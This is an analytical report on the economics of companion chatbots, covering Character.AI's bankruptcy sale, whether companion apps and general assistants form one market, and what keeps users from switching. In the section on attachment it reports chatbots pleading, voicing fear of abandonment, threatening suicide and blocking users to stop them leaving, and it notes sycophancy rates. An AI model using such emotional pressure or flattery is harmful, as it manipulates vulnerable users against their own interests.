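On December 2, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its app, brand and models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at over $32 million, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that is cash. The investment fund Octave Fund I backs the buyer. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors'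 accounts Tuesday*, found that the buyer was formed on November 13, one day before Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder at $10 million. Judge Brendan Shannon will consider the sale at a hearing on December 7 and 8.

### What the attorneys general want from the buyer

Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they would expect of any buyer. Bot Mutiny lists nine conditions:

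- Check ages by some method other than asking for a birth date.
- Restrict open-ended chat for minors.
- Remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers.
- Provide safeguards for users in crisis.
- Run a privacy program.
- Let users opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices.
- Don't train models on chats beyond what users and parents validly agreed to.
- Let everyone delete their data before the sale.
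- Stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human.

*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that none of these appeared in the model contract that Character.AI offered bidders in November. On November 24, a larger group, from 41 states and the District of Columbia, asked the court to reject the terms of the sale. At a minimum, they wanted the sale to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. They also argued that the app couldn't be sold without the safeguards that state laws require, including laws on companion chatbots.

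Character.AI has since said that it will not transfer accounts of users under 18, or data from those accounts, to the buyer. This meets part of the objection, but the company can exclude only users it knows to be minors, and the attorneys general believe that it has wrongly recorded many minors as adults.

The second condition is the most directly relevant to unilateral restraint. The attorneys general pointed out that Character.AI's ban "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". Character.AI says the buyer will maintain its safety standards, but unless the court or a state makes that binding, the new owner could restore open-ended chat for minors. A developer that wants its restraint to last has to consider who might own it later, especially if restraint makes it less profitable and more likely to be sold.

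### Whether the ban, the costs or the lawsuits ruined it

The ban is the least convincing explanation for the losses of August 2026. The minors who left would have had to bring in $8 million to $9 million a month more than they cost. If 2 million left, that is $4 to $4.50 each a month, or nine to ten times what the average user brought in. Even if the ban had driven away 8 million people, the whole difference between the counts of 20 million and 12 million, each would have had to bring in at least $1 a month after costs, more than twice what the average user brought in before costs.

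Character.AI's search for a buyer began before the ban, so the ban can't have started the company's trouble. The ban could still have done damage in other ways, for example by making the company look to investors like a shrinking business, but the company's advisers reported that potential buyers were impressed by its users and worried about its legal position.

High costs are a much better explanation. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) concludes from the filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The arithmetic above supports this. Stronger competitors may have made matters worse. *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta* (Huang) reports that the company was considering deals with Google and Meta even before Garcia sued, while larger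 rivals moved into its market.

However, many AI companies lose money and stay in business. Koebler also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have survived similar economics by repeatedly raising new money, while Google and Meta can fund AI with their advertising income. Character.AI once raised money easily too, taking in $150 million from investors in 2023 at a $1 billion valuation. Its high costs explain why it needed outside money, but they don't fully explain why nobody would provide it.

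The lawsuits help explain that. An investor who bought into Character.AI in 2025 would have taken on a share of every claim against it, including those that families had not yet filed. The evidence for this is secondhand, because the banker who described potential buyers' objections to the court wasn't the one who had approached them. Potential buyers may also have found it more polite to mention lawsuits than to call the business hopeless. Still, the explanation fits Disney's decision to spend heavily on the staff and leave the app behind.

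The auction gives some evidence that liability had been putting potential buyers off. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company is selling its assets free of earlier claims to the fullest extent that bankruptcy law allows. At least two bidders wanted to run the app once they could hope to leave the old lawsuits behind. But the winning bid equals only about six months of revenue at August's rate, which suggests that bidders still saw a costly business or expected new legal trouble. Most of the staff had left and the timetable was short, which must also have lowered the price.

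Most likely, high costs left Character.AI dependent on investors, and the lawsuits then scared them away. If so, the case is a poor argument against restraint. The suits were about how the company's chatbots had treated children when it still let children chat freely. Character.AI settled Garcia's suit before trial, so no jury decided whether its chatbot caused her son's death. But if the company had kept children out from the beginning, it would have faced far fewer of these claims and might have found someone willing to fund its losses for longer.

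A stricter Character.AI might also have grown more slowly and attracted less money. Koebler notes that the company's popularity with children drew regulators' attention, and the same popularity presumably helped it raise $150 million. The court papers described so far can't show whether a stricter version would have become large enough for its failure to attract so much public attention.

### Restraint under legal pressure

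Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors without being ordered to. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Kathleen Farley of the trade association Chamber of Progress compares the company's age checks to the voluntary ratings that film and video-game companies use. But Character.AI acted while facing several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, so its experience may differ a lot from that of a developer that holds back without such pressure.

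Legal pressure can make restraint profitable. Suppose a vendor makes $3 million a year in profit from minors before legal costs. If it expects them to lead to $10 million a year in legal claims, it gains $7 million a year by excluding them. A vendor that expects no claims would lose $3 million a year by adopting the same policy, so only that vendor would be making a sacrifice for its users. Rivals that fear the same lawsuits also have a reason to exclude minors. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters about two months after Character.AI's ban took effect, so Character.AI didn't hold back alone for long.

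Timing also matters, because a vendor that excludes children from the start avoids both harming them and being blamed for it. Character.AI gave up its teenage users and still had to answer for the previous three years. The ban was also more painful for teenagers because the company had let them grow attached to its characters. Character.AI was unlikely to win many parents' trust with a policy it adopted after a child's death and a year of litigation.

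The case is also limited because the ban covered only minors. Adults could still have open-ended chats, including romantic ones, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a companion vendor made its characters less affectionate or less clingy for everyone. Adults probably matter more to revenue, since they are more likely to have their own money.

### Figures that would separate the explanations

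The company must have records that could show much more precisely what the ban cost. The most useful ones would be these:

| Figure | How it would help |
|---|---|
| Revenue and computing costs by age group, before and after the ban | If minors brought in much more than they cost, the ban did more damage than the averages suggest |
| Weekly use and cancellations among adults from October 2025 | A sudden drop when age checks began would mean that the policy also drove away adults |
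| Monthly legal fees and settlements, minus insurance payments | These would show how much of the loss was legal and how much the company would have lost anyway |
| The 28 parties' written feedback and the terms of the rejected proposal | A buyer that would have gone ahead with protection from lawsuits would be strong evidence that liability ruined the company |

The legal costs could be large. Character.AI lost $8 million to $9 million in August on revenue of $5.3 million, so its total costs were $13.3 million to $14.3 million. Computing power and pay account for about $9.5 million of that, leaving roughly $4 million to $5 million for everything else. If most of this went to lawyers and settlements, the lawsuits were using up the company's cash as well as frightening investors. If most went to marketing, the company was spending heavily to replace users who left, and it would matter a great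 deal whether they left because of the age checks or PipSqueak 2.

Because the company tightened the limit gradually in November 2025, the age data would be especially informative. If minors' subscriptions fell each time the company shortened their daily allowance while adults' subscriptions held steady, the ban would be the likely cause, since the ads and most of the other unpopular changes affected both groups. Analysts would have to treat users who switched their declared age from 17 to 18 that month as a separate group. Their number would also give a first estimate of how many teenagers got around the ban.

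## Whether companions and general assistants are separate markets

When Character.AI stopped letting teenagers chat freely, some of them may have started confiding in ChatGPT instead. The more easily people move between companion apps and general assistants, the more a developer risks by holding back on warmth. If people who want a companion would never choose a restrained assistant anyway, the developer loses little by leaving them to Character.AI and Replika. But if the same people would happily use either, making the assistant less warm could lose some of them, and perhaps their subscriptions, to a companion app.

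### How economists draw a market

Economists usually define a market by asking how many customers would leave if prices rose. They imagine that one company owns every product in a group, such as all companion apps, and raises prices by a small but lasting amount, often 5%. The company loses only customers who leave the group, not those who switch from one companion app to another. If the increase is profitable, the group is a market of its own. Otherwise, the group is too narrow, so economists add the closest substitute, perhaps general assistants, and repeat the test.

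Suppose that one company owns all companion apps, which have 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and cost $4 to serve, for a total profit of $6,000. If the company raises the price to $10.50, it makes $6.50 on each remaining subscriber and needs about 923 of them to match its earlier profit. If 50 people leave for ChatGPT or give up chatbots, profit rises to $6,175, and companion apps are a separate market. If 120 leave, profit falls to $5,720, and the market must include something else.

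This version doesn't work for free products, because raising a price of zero by 5% leaves it at zero. In the quality version, the imaginary owner makes every companion app slightly worse and keeps the savings. For example, a free user might bring in 50 cents a month from ads and cost 40 cents to serve. If a weaker model cuts the cost to 38 cents, profit per user rises from 10 to 12 cents, so the change is profitable unless more than a sixth of users leave. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines allow for both versions.

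Changes in quality are harder to test than changes in price because people disagree about what counts as worse. A less flattering chatbot is worse for someone who wants reassurance but better for someone who wants a contract checked. The result can also depend on which product the test starts with. Replika's users might accept ChatGPT as a replacement, while ChatGPT's users, who also want help with spreadsheets, might not accept Replika. A developer that holds back on warmth mostly needs to know how many people would leave if its assistant became a little less warm, and where they would go. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind for chatbots, so the evidence is indirect.

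### What vendors report about use

The vendors' own studies are the main evidence that the markets are separate. In 2025, researchers working with OpenAI examined 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, according to WBUR (2025). The ChatGPT figures in the table come from United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The same year, Anthropic studied "affective use" of Claude, its term for personal exchanges that people start for emotional or psychological reasons. Axios reported the results in *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025). The newest figures are from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which covers about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user.

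| Product and year of study | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% of messages |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | Games and role-play | 0.4% of messages |
| Claude, 2025 | All affective use, including advice and coaching | 2.9% of conversations |
| Claude, 2025 | Companionship and role-play | About 0.5% of conversations |
| Claude, 2025 | Romantic or sexual role-play | Under 0.1% of conversations |
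| Claude, 2026 | Personal guidance of any kind | About 6% of conversations |
| Claude, 2026 | Guidance about relationships | About 0.7% of conversations |

The 2025 and 2026 rows don't show a trend, because guidance can include unemotional questions, such as asking Claude whether to change jobs. In both years, though, most people used the assistants for something other than company.

A low share can also result from restraint. Anthropic doesn't design Claude for emotional support, so someone looking for a romantic partner has little reason to open it. The figure of under 0.1% therefore suggests that Claude has few such users to lose, but it doesn't show how many Claude would have gained with a persona like Grok's Ani.

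Outsiders can't check these figures. Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, told the journalist Eileen Guo that no independent source exists to corroborate them (*We still don’t know how people are really using AI*). *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that recent company reports on general use don't mention erotic conversations, and suggests the companies may have put them in a broader category. Anthropic has since let three outside teams analyze Claude conversations, but they studied collaboration, users' feelings and productivity (Anthropic, 2026), and none set out to measure companionship.

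OpenAI now publishes regular updates, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026. Its "expressing" category, for messages that share views or feelings without seeking information or action, is a poor measure of companionship because it excludes messages such as a lonely person asking ChatGPT how to make friends. The data also leave out users with a declared age under 18 and people who have opted out of having their chats used for training (OpenAI, 2026). People with something very private to discuss may be especially likely to opt out.

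The Washington Post's *How people really use ChatGPT* reported a higher figure, finding that people discussed emotions in about 10% of 47,000 English conversations that users had shared through public links. The reporters used OpenAI's method, so the difference probably comes mostly from the sample. People don't share a random selection of their chats, and some may not have realized that theirs would be public.

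### Differences in revenue, rankings and time

Companion apps and assistants also earn very different amounts per user. Character.AI took in about 44 cents per monthly user in August 2026. Claude's subscriptions brought in $3.22 billion in the first half of the year, or about $2.20 a month for each of the 245 million users that Sensor Tower estimated for May. The comparison is rough because Claude's subscriptions include business plans. It is also weak evidence that the markets are separate, since a cheap product can take customers from an expensive one.

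App rankings have a similar weakness, because whoever compiles a ranking of companion apps has already decided to leave ChatGPT out. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini lead Apptopia's US chatbot figures, while Lovey Dovey earned the most among companion products in 2025. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) acknowledges that its estimate would be more accurate with data from more general-purpose platforms.

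Time spent is better evidence, because it reflects what people do with the products. Character.AI's chief executive put average use at about 120 minutes a day, compared with about 22 minutes in ChatGPT's app. But heavy use may be less typical of companion apps than that average suggests. MIT News reports that in a survey of companion app users by MIT researchers, only 15% logged on every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. The survey and the company's average can both be right if the average covers only people who open the app on a given day, or if a minority of users account for most of the time.

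### People who confide in general assistants

The two markets look much less separate in surveys of users. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Only 3% had ever used Character.AI, so at least seven in ten of those who get emotional support from a chatbot must use a different one, and most of them probably use ChatGPT or another assistant.

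JCOTS reported that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, apparently by adding Pew's separate figures for the two uses. Adding them double-counts people who do both, so the true share is between 10% and 14%.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a larger estimate. It found that 27% of American adults who use the internet had used AI for a social or emotional purpose in the previous six months. Of these people, 83% had used ChatGPT, 64% Gemini and 8% Character.AI.

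The 27% figure uses a very broad definition. Amusing oneself with a chatbot is enough to qualify, and 66% of the group had done so. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or about 5% and 2% of adults online. These figures are close to Pew's 4% for companionship. The researchers found their participants by asking about use of assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, so they may have missed people who use only companion apps.

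British data show a similar pattern. In a December 2025 survey of 2,000 adults, 31% of regular users had sought personal or emotional support from a language model, while only a small minority used companion apps, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026). The survey counted help with decisions as support, so many of these people may have wanted advice more than company.

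Young people are more likely to confide in chatbots. One in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from them, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Another Pew survey found that 12% of teenagers use them for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026).

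Companion apps seem to have a stronger hold on teenagers than on adults. *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,628 posts about young people's use of AI companions from Reddit forums for teenagers and for parents.

| Kind of platform named | Teenagers' posts (1,489) | Parents' posts (139) |
|---|---|---|
| Companion platform | 49% | 24% |
| General assistant | 20% | 22% |

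Among posts that named a product, teenagers mentioned Character.AI more often than ChatGPT (62% against 28%). Parents mentioned ChatGPT slightly more often (44% against 40%), perhaps because it is the chatbot parents know.

The method favors companion apps, because any mention of Character.AI was enough for a post to count, but a post about ChatGPT counted only if it described social or emotional use. The totals also suggest that Berkane and colleagues classed My AI, the chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat, as a companion. Moving it to the assistants would change the teenagers' figures to roughly 46% and 25%. Even with that change, the posts suggest that teenagers see companion apps as distinct but also confide in assistants.

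People can also shift from one use to the other. Several teenagers in these forums described falling in love with a companion they had first used as an assistant. According to Axios, Anthropic noticed in 2025 that long coaching conversations with Claude sometimes turned into companionship. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found that people used ChatGPT more for productivity and Replika more for emotional and social needs, but that users of both often moved between companionship and practical help.

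People's stated motives may therefore understate how much they use chatbots for companionship. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports on Zhang and colleagues' study of Character.AI users. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main motive, but slightly more than half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". If ChatGPT's users are similar, Pew's 4% is too low.

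### Using several chatbots at once

People can use more than one chatbot, and many seem to. Among people in the Elon University survey who used AI socially, 53% regularly used one chatbot, 31% used two and 16% used three or more. These figures may overstate how many use more than one, because Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) describes the last two groups, 47% in total, as using two or more "bots or personalities", which could include two characters in one app.

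Pew's figures roughly suggest that the average chatbot user has tried at least two chatbots, though not necessarily in the same month. In *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), the shares of adults who have ever used each of seven chatbots add up to 116%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of adults use any chatbot.

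Multi-homing can be evidence for either view. If someone uses Claude for work and Replika for companionship, making Claude less warm would change little. But someone who confides in both could respond by moving more of those conversations to Replika without deleting Claude, as in the worked example based on Ichihashi and Kim's model. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using surveys that count chatbots without asking what people use each one for.

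The products are also becoming more alike. Grok has companions, Meta lets people create characters, and ChatGPT offers a "Friendly" style. Assistants that remember earlier conversations also provide some of a companion's continuity. Even if a vendor leaves out personas, users can create their own. In the Elon University survey, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had given it a name and 16% had customized its personality.

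### How a small share can be many people

The 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship, according to Pew, are about 8% of adult chatbot users, yet companionship and role-play made up only about 0.5% of Claude conversations. Both figures can be right if these users seek companionship in about one of every 16 conversations, since 8% / 16 = 0.5%. A vendor that looks only at conversations could conclude that hardly anyone wants companionship, even though about one user in 12 sometimes does.

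Even a small share of ChatGPT's use involves many people. If 1% of its 1.2 billion weekly users sometimes treat it as a companion, that is 12 million people, the same number Character.AI's chief executive gave for his app's total monthly users. ChatGPT handles 2.5 billion messages a day, and the 1.9% about relationships and personal reflection amount to nearly 48 million.

Companionship can also take up a much larger share of time than of conversations. If companionship conversations last 30 minutes and others last three, 0.5% of conversations would account for about 5% of total time. If the 2.9% of Claude conversations that Anthropic classed as affective all lasted 30 minutes, they would account for 23%. OpenAI's percentages partly allow for this because they count messages, and longer conversations contain more of them. Companionship is therefore unlikely to dominate the time people spend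 on ChatGPT, unless many emotional conversations were classed under other categories.

Personal use of Claude rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends, and requests for emotional support also increase, according to Anthropic (2026). A developer that earns most of its money from office work may therefore underestimate how much its weekend users would notice a colder model.

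### Which parts look separate

The market for romantic and sexual role-play with a lasting character looks mostly separate from the market for restrained assistants. Claude has little of this role-play, companion apps specialize in it, and Anthropic has grown quickly without it. A developer that leaves it out probably misses some potential customers but doesn't lose existing ones. Grok is an exception because it sells both a general assistant and this kind of role-play.

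Advice and reassurance about personal life look like part of the market for general assistants. Most adults who want these from a chatbot already seem to use a general assistant, so a developer that cuts flattery is more likely to lose users to a warmer Gemini than to a companion app like Replika. It would also be cutting flattery in relationship advice, where users push back most. Anthropic found that people pushed back against Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas of personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations. Anthropic trained its next models to flatter less in these conversations, but it hasn't reported whether people seeking relationship advice came back.

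The Elon University survey gives a rough idea of how much business is at stake. Of the people who used AI socially, 24% said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. That is about 6.5% of adults online, or roughly one chatbot user in eight. A developer that only makes its model more candid should lose far fewer users, because people could still talk to it about their lives.

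Teenagers are harder to assign to one market. They name companion apps so often that these may be a separate market for role-play, but many also confide in ChatGPT. JCOTS concludes that separating companions from other chatbots used for companionship is "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because both can cause the same harms. That is a judgment about risk, and it could be right even if few users would switch between the two. Legislators have similar trouble telling them apart when they have to define a companion chatbot.

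### Measuring where users go

Economists would settle this question with diversion ratios. When an assistant gets slightly worse and loses users, its diversion ratio to companion apps is the share of those users who move to one. Suppose a vendor runs the six-month experiment proposed earlier, and the more reserved version of its model loses 10,000 more users than the standard version. If 500 of those 10,000 move to a companion app and 6,000 to another assistant, the diversion ratios are 5% and 60%. The vendor would then be competing mainly with other assistants and hardly at all with companion apps. If the two ratios were reversed, it would have to treat Character.AI as a close competitor.

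Because so many people use several chatbots, the vendor should also measure diversion in minutes. A user who keeps the assistant for work but moves an hour of evening conversation to Replika wouldn't appear among the 10,000. The vendor's own data would show the lost hour, but not that the user spent it on Replika.

Past events could provide some of this information without a new experiment. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, its most devoted users lost a warm model on a known date. A firm such as Apptopia could check whether people who had used ChatGPT heavily late at night installed companion apps more often in the following weeks than other ChatGPT users did. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers in November 2025 allows a test in the other direction. If teenagers who lost access began to spend more time in ChatGPT, and similar teenagers who had never used Character.AI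 did not, the two products are substitutes at least for the affected teenagers. Outages would be less useful, because the product people use for an hour may not be the one they would switch to permanently.

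## What it costs a user to switch chatbots

The difficulty of switching may keep someone with a chatbot even when they would prefer another. This gives a restrained developer some protection, since a slightly more engaging rival may not be worth the trouble. But it also protects the rival. If the rival forms a bond with someone first, a more candid chatbot has to be much better to win that person over.

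Suppose a user would gain 2 units of value a month from a more engaging rival but lose 10 units once by switching. The gains would match the loss after 10 / 2 = 5 months. If a tool that copies the old chatbot's memory reduced the loss to 2 units, the gains would match it after one month. A user who expects a better chatbot to come out in three months would stay in the first case and switch in the second.

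New users have no existing chatbot to give up, so they would pick the engaging rival. A restrained vendor that relied on switching costs would keep many of its existing users but fall behind as the market grew. Economists such as Paul Klemperer have long argued that switching costs give sellers an incentive to treat customers well until they are locked in and worse afterward. A chatbot vendor could do this by making a companion delightful for a month and clingy after that.

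### No friends to leave behind

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) calls the cost of switching chatbots negligible, since a user can open another browser tab. A chatbot is about as useful to one person whether a thousand or a billion others use it. The paper contrasts this with social networks, where a whole group can stay on a network that most of them dislike because quitting means leaving friends behind.

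It helps a restrained developer that an engaging rival can't win over a whole group of friends at once, and that a vendor with few users can still offer a good product. Computer games may be a better comparison than Facebook. Some games are built to hold players as long as possible and earn a lot that way, but they haven't driven out the others, because a player tired of one can buy another. But the restrained developer's own users can leave just as easily.

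Chatbots can still lock users in without network effects. People who turn to a chatbot because they are lonely or depressed may find it harder to quit than most gamers do. Character.AI also has a weak network effect, because its users make characters for each other.

### Memory and chat history

Many chatbots now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this the most potent form of lock-in yet, stronger than that of business software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that when the stored history includes intimate disclosures, leaving becomes psychologically as well as practically difficult.

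Vendors have since made memory easier to move. When Anthropic introduced memory in Claude, people could bring over their ChatGPT memories by hand but not with one click, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude Memory just launched and it syncs with ChatGPT*. In 2026 Anthropic added an import tool, which it says takes less than a minute. The user pastes a prepared prompt into the old chatbot, asking it to list everything it remembers, then pastes the answer into Claude. Google launched a similar tool for Gemini on March 26, 2026, and lets people upload a file of their old conversations, according to *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026). By July, *PromptPET* (2026) described memory as a portable asset.

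The transfer is far from complete. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Someone who has told ChatGPT about a divorce could therefore find that Claude has kept their coding preferences but not the divorce. Google's tools exclude users under 18. Both companies also rely on the old chatbot to write an accurate summary, so a vendor could obstruct transfers by training its model to leave things out, though there is no sign that any has.

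The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation could help users switch, because it gives people a right to receive the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable form. European regulators interpret this right as excluding what the company has inferred, which includes part of a chatbot's memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT's system has much more control than the user over what goes into its memory. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reported that OpenAI's data export didn't appear to include memory entries in September 2026. Conversations are easier to transfer, and a new chatbot could work out most of the same facts from them.

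### Subscriptions

In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) used American card payments to study subscriptions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Only 20% to 45% of subscribers, depending on the company, were still paying a year later. Switching rose when a company released a major new model, and consumers increasingly treated the services as close substitutes. Egan and colleagues take these patterns as a sign of low switching costs.

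Receipts sent by email suggest more loyalty.

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | Subscribers still paying after a year, four companies | 20% to 45% |
| The investment firm a16z, using YipitData's figures | ChatGPT subscribers still paying after a year | 68% |
| a16z | Gemini subscribers still paying after a year | 57% |
| YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* | ChatGPT subscribers without Claude, still paying after six months | 80.4% |
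| YipitData | ChatGPT subscribers who also paid for Claude, still paying for ChatGPT after six months | 72.5% |

YipitData may miss cancellations, which would make retention look too high. Card data may miss people who start paying in another way, so retention would look too low. The true figure for ChatGPT is probably in between, and even 68% would mean that about a third of subscribers leave each year. Neither source shows how many of them kept using ChatGPT on a free plan. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, points out that the card data exclude free users and company accounts.

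Some subscribers stay only because they forget to cancel. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) looked at various subscription services in months when a customer's payment card was replaced and the customer had to renew actively. Cancellations were much higher in those months, and the paper estimates that inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue from a given group of subscribers. A developer that held back on warmth would also benefit from this inertia, since it would keep collecting fees for a while from customers who had switched to a rival for conversation.

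Switching takes little extra effort for people who already pay for two chatbots. YipitData followed 2,439 Americans who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude in December 2025. Six months later, 24.7% paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT. This is encouraging for a vendor that sells no companions, although these customers may have stayed with Claude because it is good at programming.

### Phones, email and habit

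A chatbot that comes with a phone or a social network takes no effort to find, and one that reads a person's email is hard to replace. Gemini can draw on Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and past searches if the user allows it, and no import tool can give Claude the same access to this data. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, suggests that such connections may be what keeps customers once they see chatbots as interchangeable. The American Bazaar also attributes Gemini's growth to these connections. If so, Google could make Gemini less flattering with little risk of losing users, while a developer without a phone operating system or an email service would have to be more careful.

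A default chatbot can still lose users quickly, as the high churn of Meta AI's app shows. ChatGPT, which most people had to seek out, kept its users much better in early 2026. Its monthly churn was 25%, well below Claude's and Grok's, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*.

Habit is probably one reason people stay with a chatbot. Awan and colleagues surveyed active chatbot users in late 2025, mostly from technology forums. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT rated ChatGPT 4.16 out of 5 on average, while people who had started with another chatbot rated it 2.82. Familiarity could explain the gap, but so could selection, because someone who began with Claude and still uses it probably had reasons to prefer it. Only 12 of the 139 ChatGPT users in the survey had switched from another main chatbot, compared with 14 of the 45 Claude users, and 11 of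 those 14 came from ChatGPT.

Survey respondents were also asked what frustrated them most. Of 170 answers, 26 were about censorship and five about sycophancy. Dislike of flattery doesn't seem to be pushing many people to look for a more candid chatbot, at least in this group.

A shock can quickly break users' habits. EMARKETER reports that ChatGPT's daily uninstall rate tripled after OpenAI announced a deal with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. By the end of May, ChatGPT's share of the assistant market had fallen below half for the first time, to 46.4%, according to Fortune (2026), though much of that decline may reflect new users choosing Gemini or Claude. In Taiwan, 76.7% of people on free plans told the government's Fair Trade Commission that they would move to another free service if quality fell, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Survey Finds 76.7% of Free AI Users Would Switch*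 (2026). The phone poll may overstate how many would actually switch, but free users have little to lose by doing so.

### Attachment to a character

Someone who loves a particular companion can't move it to another app. An import tool might carry over the facts it had stored, but not its voice or the feeling of a shared past. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. ChatGPT users felt less close to the chatbot than to any of the people they were asked about, even acquaintances and strangers.

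De Freitas argues that companion apps hold people in two ways. Psychologists distinguish the attachment system, which leads people to seek comfort when they are upset, from the caregiving system, which leads them to comfort others who seem upset. A companion app can provide comfort, as a favorite car or a celebrity can, but it can also seem to need comfort by saying it is lonely. A user who leaves it gives up a source of comfort and also feels that they are abandoning someone in need.

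The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for the caregiving half. De Freitas relies mainly on the goodbye experiments described earlier, in which people stayed longer when the companion aroused their curiosity than when it appealed for their care. But the participants had only just met the companion. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached, though nobody seems to have tested this.

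Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026) describes what these appeals look like in long relationships. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with a chatbot as young adults. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chat histories, chosen in response to prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation.

Some companion chatbots made leaving harder. One repeatedly asked a woman whether she really loved it, and she kept reassuring it. Another told a student who was tired of studying that it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A third threatened to kill itself when its user wanted to break up. An AI boyfriend blocked a woman after arguments, and she used up her free messages making up with it and had to pay for more.

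Six of the 16 relationships had ended, so these tactics don't hold everyone. The suicide threat left the woman who received it afraid to try another AI relationship. Another user had based her companion on a mentally ill character from a book, so the company may not have intended the threat. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships, so their study shows that these obstacles exist but not how common they are. They also didn't measure whether the pleas made anyone stay longer.

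Six of the participants had their relationship with a general assistant rather than a companion app, including three with ChatGPT and one with Claude and Gemini. The student whose companion expressed fear of losing him was using ChatGPT. A developer that sells no personas may therefore have some deeply attached users, and its model may even have pleaded with them.

Attachment changes the earlier calculation. Suppose someone would gain 2 units of benefit a month by switching from their companion chatbot to a candid assistant, but would lose 10 units through lost memory and habits and 20 through grief and guilt. They would need 15 months to make up for these losses. A memory-import tool that saved 8 units would shorten this only to 11 months. Import tools therefore help users leave a restrained assistant more than they help users leave a clingy companion.

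A developer that makes its model more reserved after users have grown fond of it also makes it easier for them to switch to a rival. The users who protested over GPT-4o felt they had already lost the character they cared about, so they had less reason to stay with ChatGPT. A developer whose model is reserved from the start avoids this problem, but its users will be less attached to begin with.

### Who is most locked in

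People devoted to one companion chatbot look the most locked in, followed by people whose assistant is connected to their email and files. Free users who mostly ask questions look the least locked in. This ranking is a guess based on separate studies, because nobody seems to have measured switching costs in the same way for all these groups.

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a Stanford study, asked American adults how much money they would need to give up chatbots for a month. In March 2026 the average was $124.50 but the median was only $11.40, so a minority must value them very highly. To measure the cost of switching, researchers could instead ask people to give up only their usual chatbot while keeping its rivals, then pay some of them to do it. If someone wants $30 to switch for a month to a chatbot with an empty memory and $12 to switch to one with their full history, the history is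 worth $18 to them. The remaining $12 reflects habit, attachment or a real preference for the product. If attachment is what holds companion users, copying their history should reduce their price by much less than the 60% in this example.

Any rise in cancellations when subscribers have to enter a new card number would show how much of a vendor's income comes from people who no longer want the service but haven't cancelled. Comparing the rise for Replika with the rise for ChatGPT would help to separate customers who are attached to their chatbot from those who have forgotten to cancel.

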